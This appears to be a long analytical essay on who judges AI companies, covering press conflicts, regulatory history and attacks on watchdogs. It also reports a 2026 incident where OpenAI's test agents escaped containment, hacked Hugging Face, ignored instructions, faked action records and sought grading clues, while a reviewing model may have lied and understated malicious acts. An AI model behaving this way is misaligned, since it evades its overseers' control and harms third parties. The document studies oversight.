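The Index's experts also criticised Anthropic over its military work, including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. They could not investigate the strike themselves and had to rely on press reports, as churches, legislators and the UN panel often do.

Journalists can't compel anyone to talk, so they depend on documents and on people willing to speak. When a source is named, readers can consider that person's interests, but many employees won't be named because they could lose their jobs or shares. The Associated Press allows its reporters to use an anonymous source only for information, not opinion, and only if the source is reliable, has direct knowledge and won't speak on the record. Readers then have to trust the reporter's judgment of the source, much as they had to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted. A leaked document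 is stronger evidence than an anonymous account because the reporter can ask the company whether it is genuine.

A careful reporter asks the company to respond to an accusation before publishing it, and prints the answer. Axios's article on the Index included a response from Mistral, the lowest-ranked company. Some countries, such as France and Germany, give people a legal right of reply, but the US Supreme Court struck down such a law in Florida in 1974, so in America offering a reply is a matter of professional ethics. A reply can correct a mistake before it spreads, but it can't settle a dispute when the company holds the evidence, as with OpenAI's denial that it dismissed three researchers over safety concerns.

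Good outlets correct their errors publicly, which gives readers a track record to judge, although fewer people usually see the correction than saw the mistake. Many weaknesses in reporting are never corrected because no single statement is false. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who co-authored the Leiden Declaration, reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that some of his colleagues worry that the media repeat the industry's publicity uncritically. When ten newspapers run the same wire story or company announcement, their coverage counts as one piece of evidence.

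### Publishers that AI companies pay

Many publishers now sell AI companies the right to use their articles. OpenAI has signed deals with AP, the Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast, the Guardian and the Washington Post, among others, and has paid for Axios to open local newsrooms. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That was roughly 0.5% of News Corp's revenue at the time, but a small publisher might depend on such a deal much more.

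Research suggests that advertising can bias press coverage in the advertiser's favor. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them, but found no such pattern in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that US newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly, and that competition for readers reduced this bias.

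The recall study is the closer parallel, because it suggests that editors may protect a customer by leaving a story out, which readers can't detect. Unlike advertising, a licensing contract usually runs for years at an agreed price, so an AI company can't easily cancel it over one bad story. The pressure on editors should be greatest near renewal.

Other publishers have the opposite interest. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published its investigation of ChatGPT users who had lost touch with reality. Reporters at large papers usually work separately from the lawyers and the people who negotiate licences, and the Times regularly mentions the lawsuit in its coverage. Even so, a damaging story about OpenAI is somewhat more convincing from an outlet that OpenAI pays. Publishers with neither a deal nor a lawsuit still have a stake, because people who get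 their news from a chatbot may stop visiting news sites.

Foundations pay for some AI reporting too. Transformer, which has criticised both OpenAI's safeguards and Anthropic's draft bill, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which takes grants from donors worried about AI's dangers. Vox has disclosed more about its ties than most outlets. It has noted its publisher's agreement with OpenAI in its articles on AI, and in one section it has also mentioned a funder whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Any outlet that covers a company it is paid by or is suing could add a similar two-sentence note to every article about that company.

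## Who judged OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They reached some of its internal systems and copied private code. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

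### OpenAI's account of itself

Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents working on the hacking benchmark that later led to the attack, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alarm, staff found evidence that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, added restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the worst of the attack on Hugging Face began.

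These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. But in its account of early July, OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the restart. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance. Yet the staff who handled the June alarm had already found a message board, so an investigator would want to know why the leaders hadn't heard about it.

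OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often claim that such work is legally privileged, though Capital One tried this with its consultant's report and failed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation. The committee has apparently published no findings.

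### Six days inside the company

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
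2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had just proposed for investigating such incidents in general, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of the seven is about whether anyone at OpenAI made a bad decision. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. It left out three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

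OpenAI also set the dates for the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript it read dated from 7 July or later. The May warning and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which peaked on 19 July, fell outside both periods.

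Within these limits, OpenAI gave the team good access and later expanded it. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and raised the total to about 1,300. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data.

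METR tested whether OpenAI's data were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could reveal a careless omission but might miss a deliberate one that affected both.

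The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, and these fakes all appear to have been small tests. Contrary to the usual explanation of the attack, METR found that the agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, and only secondarily for its answers.

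A serious weakness of the investigation was that three people couldn't read all the material in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught it making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI had locked away the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the team had no access to it.

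METR could add little about the missed warnings. It repeats OpenAI's account of the alarm on 5 July and the restart, but the terms of its review didn't allow it to judge either, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Its findings about the benchmark are more useful on this point. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be hacked in the permitted way. OpenAI could have anticipated that an impossible task would give an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat.

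### Was it independent?

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers are therefore better able to judge METR's report on OpenAI than its later assessment of Anthropic, which lost much of its best evidence.

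OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is a good reason to discount the report's favorable comments about OpenAI, but a weaker reason to doubt its count of the agents.

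Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". This is true, and Cotra herself said the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering. But a company that only wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to invite the team back with four times as much data.

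### The UN panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September. The paper drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, so it contributed interpretation rather than new facts.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson of the incident was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", which is a judgment on OpenAI's conduct. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It made no recommendations and did not estimate the chance of a severe loss of control.

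The panel's agreement with METR is weak confirmation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly all public knowledge of the incident comes from four sources: OpenAI's report, METR's report, a talk by OpenAI's researchers and a blog post by Hugging Face. Only Hugging Face had substantial evidence that OpenAI hadn't supplied.

### The official inquiries

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal documents. In his letter, Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report and called the company's handling of the test "reckless", so he had judged OpenAI before receiving any answers. He may be right,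 but his inquiry is less likely to clear OpenAI if the documents support the company. No answers, hearing or subpoena appear to have become public since.

The FTC's inquiry has more force because the agency can ask a court to enforce the demands it sent OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also investigating the evaluator METR, one of the other judges. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reported that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

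The FTC could ask METR for its private report to OpenAI and its notes from the six days. That would help the agency learn what OpenAI redacted, but it would also give other companies a reason to keep evaluators out. The FTC has announced no findings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He can also rely on the promises OpenAI made when it restructured, which require it to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. The restart on 7 July looks like such a decision, but to show a breach, Bonta would need evidence of who decided to restart and whether commercial pressure influenced them. Alabama and Montana have also opened investigations, and Florida cited the break-in when it asked a court to restrain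 OpenAI. None of the four states has published findings about the incident.

OpenAI apologized most plainly in Australia, at a hearing about related incidents. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites without being directed to. "We also should have handled our response better," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

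| Judge | Who started the inquiry | What it could see | Its main question | What it has published | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company | All its surviving records | What happened, and how can we prevent a repeat? | A 37-page report | Changes inside the company |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, by invitation | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers | How did the agents behave and reason? | A 91-page report | Nothing |
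| UN panel | The panel | Public documents and research | What does the incident reveal about control of AI? | A brief | Nothing |
| Senate subcommittee | Its chair | What OpenAI hands over, unless the subcommittee issues a subpoena | How did OpenAI handle the incident? | Its opening letter | No penalty, but it can propose laws |
| FTC | The agency | Documents and testimony it can compel | Did the companies harm or mislead consumers? | No findings | Orders, and fines for breaking them |
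| California's attorney general | The attorney general | Documents he can compel | How secure are OpenAI's models, and what risks do they pose? | No findings | A lawsuit |

None of the judges in the table that could punish OpenAI have published any findings, so the detailed findings all come from judges without that power.

### The agents or their managers?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that focusing on the agents helps OpenAI escape blame for a series of its own failures. They count 64 days from the first warning in May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July. Two of the four, Stephanie Nguyen and Erie Meyer, were chief technologists at US consumer protection agencies, so a preference for enforcement is unsurprising.

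The terms of METR's investigation support them. Apart from OpenAI's own advisers, METR's investigators are the only outsiders known to have examined the incident from inside the company, and their task was to study the agents. Almost everything the public knows about the managers' conduct comes from OpenAI itself. The 91-page report has a great deal of detail on how the agents organised themselves, but almost none on how OpenAI decided to restart the tests.

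But their timeline makes the June warning look worse than it was. It applies METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the message board that staff found on 27 June, but METR was counting activity on a different board, which the agents set up on 8 July after OpenAI wiped the earlier one. The on-call team had therefore seen evidence of something much smaller when it let the run continue. The decision on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew agents had taken control of one of its systems.

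Evidence about the agents can also strengthen a case against managers. METR found that the instructions told agents to use only the permitted method, and that many acknowledged this instruction but ignored it. If a company relied on such instructions for safety, its safeguard was weak. Investigators also need to understand the agents' behaviour to judge whether OpenAI's fixes will work on the next model. But an investigation should go beyond the agents' behaviour, which METR's terms did not allow.

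### A crash investigator for AI

On 30 July, while METR's team was on its first visit to OpenAI, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation that would also examine the safeguards, as MeriTalk reported. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) described a call by Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI and a co-author, Llerena, for a permanent federal body to do this work, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It would have subpoena power, rules for preserving records, fixed triggers for opening an investigation and protection for confidential information.

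The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the US and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because a safety investigator may have to criticise the regulator. After a collision over the Potomac killed 67 people in January 2025, the board found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to act on warnings about the risk (editorial, The Washington Times, 2026).

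AI would need the same separation. According to LawAI, the UK's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that announced serious containment failures of their own this summer, so a testing institute may itself need investigating. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would license verifiers, and an investigator inside Commerce might have to report that its own department had licensed a bad one.

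NTSB investigators don't need a company's permission to enter an accident site, take wreckage and flight recorders, inspect company records, or compel testimony. Manufacturers and airlines usually lend engineers, and the board depends on their expertise, but it leads the investigation and keeps the companies' lawyers out.

The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause, but it doesn't decide who is legally to blame and can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer but may reject. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) complained that a bill responding to the Potomac collision would leave out many of its recommendations, including a requirement for collision-warning technology.

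US law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This makes witnesses more willing to speak candidly and keeps the board from becoming an expert witness for one side. Lawyers can still generally use the investigators' factual reports and obtain the company's own records through discovery. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could not show a jury the board's conclusion that the restart caused the attack, but it could still demand the emails in which OpenAI's staff discussed restarting.

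A body like this would have filled most of the gaps in METR's investigation. It could have started with the first warning in May and followed the agents past 13 July. It could have questioned the on-call team and whoever approved the restart, and decided for itself which redactions were justified. An employee under subpoena has a legal duty to answer, so Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI about how much he could tell METR would have been less likely to arise.

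It might even have prevented the attack, depending on what triggered an investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the takeover of its internal system might have brought investigators in on 5 July, before the tests resumed. Under a rule that covered only actual harm, they would have arrived after the attack.

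The NTSB model has weaknesses. The board took more than a year to publish its report on the Potomac collision, and OpenAI could release several models in that time. An AI investigator would have to publish early findings within weeks, as the NTSB often does. It would also have as much material to review as METR and might have to hand much of the reading to AI. A board that is independent of regulators can still be subject to the president's control. Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in 2025, and the ruling in *Slaughter* may make such dismissals easier, although courts might treat a board with no enforcement powers differently.

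Nguyen and colleagues might still be dissatisfied, because a board that avoids assigning blame can't hold managers to account. But the board would examine managers' decisions when looking for causes, as the Potomac investigation examined the FAA's. The FTC or an attorney general would then have to decide whether the managers' decisions broke the law.

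## How is a judge's authority won, and how is it attacked?

Airlines usually accept the National Transportation Safety Board's account of a crash, although the board can't fine them. A new investigator of AI companies with the same legal powers wouldn't have that acceptance at first.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their interests. It has moral legitimacy when people approve of what it does. It has cognitive legitimacy when it is easy to understand and taken for granted, so few people think to ask why it should exist.

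METR has some pragmatic legitimacy, because journalists and legislators use its findings, and some moral legitimacy, because many people approve of its refusal to take company money. It has very little cognitive legitimacy, because almost nobody would be surprised if a frontier developer turned it away. If a listed company refused an audit, by contrast, investors would sell their shares without waiting for an explanation.

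A judge can have all three forms and still be wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators had written credit ratings into their own rules, so the rating agencies' authority was about as taken for granted as a private judge's can be. Yet the agencies were giving top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

### Thalidomide and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans can buy. In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and one of the main limits on it. Congress, scientists, drug companies and the public each had to believe the agency was competent, and each could challenge it if they stopped believing that.

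For its first three decades the FDA mostly policed labels and adulterated products, and it couldn't keep a new drug off the market. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. FDA staff worked hard to recover the remaining bottles, and in 1938 Congress gave the agency power to review drugs for safety before they went on sale.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the evidence of safety was too thin. She kept asking for more while the company complained to her and her superiors. Nobody yet knew that the drug harmed unborn children. The drug still wasn't on sale in the US when doctors abroad linked it to a wave of severe birth defects in late 1961. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010)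 that Kelsey's refusal was "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation.

Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay on Carpenter's book by a former FDA employee, recounts that a bill to strengthen the agency was failing in Congress in the summer of 1962. Staff of the Senate subcommittee behind the bill leaked the story of Kelsey's decision, by then more than a year old, to the Washington Post, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed a law that let the FDA require proof that drugs work.

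Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that the FDA gained. It can order companies to act, for example to recall a product; it can keep a drug off the market; and it can define the terms everyone else uses, which he calls conceptual power. For example, it codified the phases of clinical trials and settled what counts as "efficacy". In AI, the companies still hold most of the conceptual power, since each writes its own danger thresholds and decides what would count as crossing them. Outside judges' concepts are rarely taken up, but others, including the UN panel, have adopted METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete.

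A reputation for catching dangerous products can also make a judge too strict. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured. Critics complained for years that new medicines reached Europeans sooner, and in the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer pushed the FDA to move faster. An AI judge that became famous for stopping one bad model would have a similar reason to be too strict with the next.

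The FDA's standing has fallen since. In 2000, 61% of Americans said it did a good or excellent job ensuring drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, two years after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, only 36% did. The fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 for reviews of their applications also raised suspicions that the agency served the industry. Yet the Asterisk essay argues that the FDA was doing a better job by the late 2010s than at the height of its fame, partly because those fees helped it to more than double its staff. The essay is by a former FDA employee, who may be inclined to think so. But outsiders can check the faster reviews and more thorough factory inspections, which suggest that a judge can improve while its reputation gets worse.

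### A private tester with no power at all

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started with much less. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, small fires kept breaking out in a building lit by 100,000 electric bulbs. The city's fire insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a history on Encyclopedia.com. *129 Years*, by Brady, the president of UL's research arm, recounts that Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894.

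Merrill's reports had no legal force. They mattered because insurers had to pay for fires and wanted to know which products caused them. Electrical standards were multiplying, and in 1896 a conference of national organisations drafted a common set. According to a history by PASS, the conference sent the draft to more than 1,200 interested parties in the US and Europe and revised it in response to their comments. The insurers' national board then adopted the result in place of its own rules. Local inspectors also came to look for UL's mark, and federal workplace rules now require many electrical products to carry a mark from UL or another approved laboratory. By 1998, more than 14 billion UL marks were appearing on new products each year.

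Manufacturers pay for UL's tests, so UL has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors. It probably fared better because a manufacturer gains nothing from a lenient mark if insurers and inspectors don't trust it. The standards are public, and a rival laboratory can repeat the test. A badly wired lamp also tends to catch fire fairly soon, and anyone can see from the mark who certified it.

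### How far AI judges have come

The two histories share five steps, though not in a fixed order.

| Step | FDA | UL | Judges of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible failure | Deaths from elixir of sulfanilamide, 1937 | Electrical fires | The Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
| A correct adverse finding that cost a company something | Refusal to approve thalidomide | Refusals of its mark, none of them as famous | Correct findings, but few known costs |
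| Published methods | Rules for clinical trials | Public safety standards | Partly, with much evidence redacted |
| A right of reply | Companies can answer objections and request a hearing | Manufacturers can fix a product and resubmit it | Companies comment on drafts and can redact them |
| Adoption by someone with power | Congress, 1938 and 1962 | Insurers, then inspectors | Beginning in the EU, Illinois and Connecticut |

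Judges of AI companies have had their visible failure, and several have been right about something. AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and METR found an error in how Anthropic had counted its survey answers. But unlike Kelsey's finding, neither stopped a company from doing something profitable. Zico Kolter's committee delayed two OpenAI models, but the public doesn't know its reasons and so can't credit it with being right.

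Proving a judge of AI companies right may also be harder. Europeans took thalidomide and most Americans didn't, so the world could see what Kelsey had prevented. A frontier developer usually releases a model in most countries at about the same time. If a judge persuades it to hold the model back everywhere, nobody will find out what the model would have done. The EU could produce such a comparison by accident if its AI Office blocked a model that Americans went on using.

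AI companies already have more right of reply than they need. A fair procedure lets the company correct mistakes and publish its objections beside the finding. Redaction rights go further and weaken the published methods that the judge's reputation depends on.

Adoption has started before the other steps are complete. Illinois will require audits from 2028, although people don't yet agree on how to do a thorough one. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since Congress gave the FDA its power to review drugs before the agency had worked out how to use it. But a judge that gains legal authority early has little reputation to protect it from attack.

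### Telling a fair challenge from an attempt to silence

Many attacks on judges are justified. A judge may have hidden a conflict of interest, made a mistake, ruled on something it never examined, or kept its methods secret. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 overlooks job offers is fair, and so is the complaint that the UN panel doesn't publish its members' declarations of interest.

Two questions help separate such challenges from attempts to silence a judge. Does the challenger dispute the finding or give a reason to doubt it? And would they raise the same objection to a judge who had reached a favourable verdict?

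Facebook's reply to one critic is an example of a fair challenge. In a 2021 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content online, attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. Facebook replied that the researchers had looked at only 483 posts from 30 groups, and that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on its platform. The 0.05% figure was less damaging than it sounded, because the total included views of accurate posts about vaccines. But anyone could assess both objections, and CCDH could keep publishing.

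Facebook had an obvious interest in discrediting the report, but a challenger's interest hardly matters when the challenger offers evidence that others can check. Whether the challenger holds other judges to the same standard matters more when it attacks a judge's motives, methods or right to speak, because nearly every judge has some weakness and a challenger can choose whose to mention.

### Lawsuits that cost more than they claim

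CCDH faced a very different challenge after Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. In February 2023 the group estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X sued that July, alleging that CCDH had collected posts automatically in breach of X's terms and used a borrowed login to reach X's data through Brandwatch, a firm that analyses social media.

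X's lawyer told the court that the case was about data security. A company can reasonably object to someone using a login without permission, and a good cause doesn't excuse a watchdog from its contracts. But nearly all the damages X sought were for revenue it lost when advertisers read CCDH's work and stopped buying. According to the judge's order, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (Breyer, 2024), X claimed "at least tens of millions of dollars" in lost revenue, compared with over $5,000, besides legal fees, for the cost of investigating the unauthorised access and related losses.

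X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's statements were false. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024), Breyer wrote that the company wanted "to have it both ways" by avoiding the burdens of a defamation claim while seeking damages for harm to its reputation. He concluded that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and dismissed it under a California law against such suits. X appealed, and the appeal judges also seemed sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

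X's dispute with Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, is harder to classify. X's defamation suit in Ireland does address the watchdog's finding. In December 2025 a US appeals court lifted an order blocking that suit, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). But X had also sued in Texas and Singapore, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees. Even a claim that belongs in court can become a way to exhaust an opponent when a company brings it in three countries.

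Lawsuits are an effective attack even when they fail, because they are expensive to defend against. Suppose a watchdog with a budget of $2 million publishes ten critical reports a year, and each has a 5% chance of provoking a suit that costs $1 million to defend. The watchdog then has a 40% chance of facing at least one suit a year, and its expected legal costs are $500,000, a quarter of its budget, even if it wins every case. California's law lets defendants who win early recover their fees, but many places have no such law.

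Researchers who studied election rumours have been accused of overreach. In 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, filed a suit accusing them of running a vast programme of surveillance and censorship. The charge was serious if true, since a research group that helped officials suppress lawful speech would deserve to lose its standing. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), by one of the defendants, reports that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026, after the plaintiffs had obtained the documents they asked for, and that an appeals court agreed in November. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already silenced people. The Stanford group that helped run the research had lost most of its staff by mid-2024, though Stanford denied dismantling the group.

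### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had criticised OpenAI's restructuring because of its own interest in how charities use their assets. Another was Encode, which had also worked on California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home.

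OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

Part of this defence is sound. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and if Musk had been funding Encode, the public would have wanted to know. A critic's funding can be a reason to doubt its verdict, and people ask METR about its funding too. But OpenAI could have asked Encode about its funding more narrowly.

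Calvin's subpoena went much further. OpenAI asked for "all my private communications on SB 53", according to his account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. A list of donors would have answered the question about Musk, but those messages could show how Encode had lobbied for the bill and whom it had talked to. It's hard to imagine OpenAI demanding the private messages of a nonprofit that had praised its restructuring. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

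The subpoenas could do damage whatever OpenAI intended. Tyler Johnston, who runs another recipient, the Midas Project, said that his group had found it very hard to get insurance since. Musk's lawyers used the same legal process to obtain Greg Brockman's private diary, as Johnston's critics might point out, but Brockman was a defendant accused of misusing a charity, while most of the nonprofits had only criticised OpenAI.

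### Taking away access

A company that needs nobody's permission can silence a judge without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Its researchers compared the copies with Facebook's public archive and found political advertisements missing from it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project.

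Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission obliged it to act. Facebook had particular reason to take privacy seriously, having paid a $5 billion penalty two years earlier. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements, not private posts. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

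Even if Facebook was right about the extension, disabling the researchers' accounts went further than its complaint justified. It also cut them off from Facebook's advertising archive and from CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook offered for studying public posts, neither of which had anything to do with the extension. Facebook was meanwhile helping other academics study the 2020 election on terms it had negotiated, so it objected only to research it couldn't supervise.

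Outsiders who test AI models through ordinary accounts run the same risk, because the companies' terms often forbid the kind of probing that finds flaws. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research. Invited evaluators have more to lose, including their contacts inside the company. METR lost some of its contacts at OpenAI when the company dismissed three safety researchers, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

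### Visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. It accused them of leading efforts "to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*. The department relied on a legal provision covering people whose entry could seriously harm foreign policy.

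One of the five, Thierry Breton, was a former European commissioner who had clashed with Musk over an online interview with Donald Trump. The other four ran private groups, according to PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*: Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German organisation HateAid, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. Ballon and von Hodenberg told Fortune (2025) that the ban was "an act of repression".

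The government's argument is strongest against Breton. An official who can help bring large fines against a platform may frighten it into removing lawful speech by Americans, and their government has a legitimate interest in preventing that. The argument is weaker against Ahmed, who can't fine anyone and relies on persuasion, by publishing a report and asking advertisers to leave. His group also judges AI companies. In January 2026 it estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

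The bans were part of a wider policy against foreigners whose work the administration regards as censorship. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued over the policy in March 2026. The administration replied that the policy targeted people who help foreign governments censor Americans, and that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

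On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy. He accepted that the government may exclude foreign officials who censor Americans, but found that the policy also applied to researchers and fact-checkers who favoured more content moderation, and not to those who favoured less. The policy plainly treated the two views unequally. In the judge's words, the government was pressing its "enforcement thumb against one side of the scale".

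The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* describes how some researchers had already stopped or narrowed their work. The institute represents the coalition, so it has a reason to stress the damage, but the judge also found that these effects had injured the coalition. His ruling doesn't finally decide whether the policy is constitutional, and the Human Rights Research Center points out that it doesn't settle any individual's case.

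Ahmed, a permanent resident of the US whose wife and child are citizens, fared worse. On 8 September a judge in New York dismissed his separate suit to block his detention and deportation (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling meant she had no jurisdiction to hear them. She left an earlier order protecting him in place for five more business days so that he could appeal.

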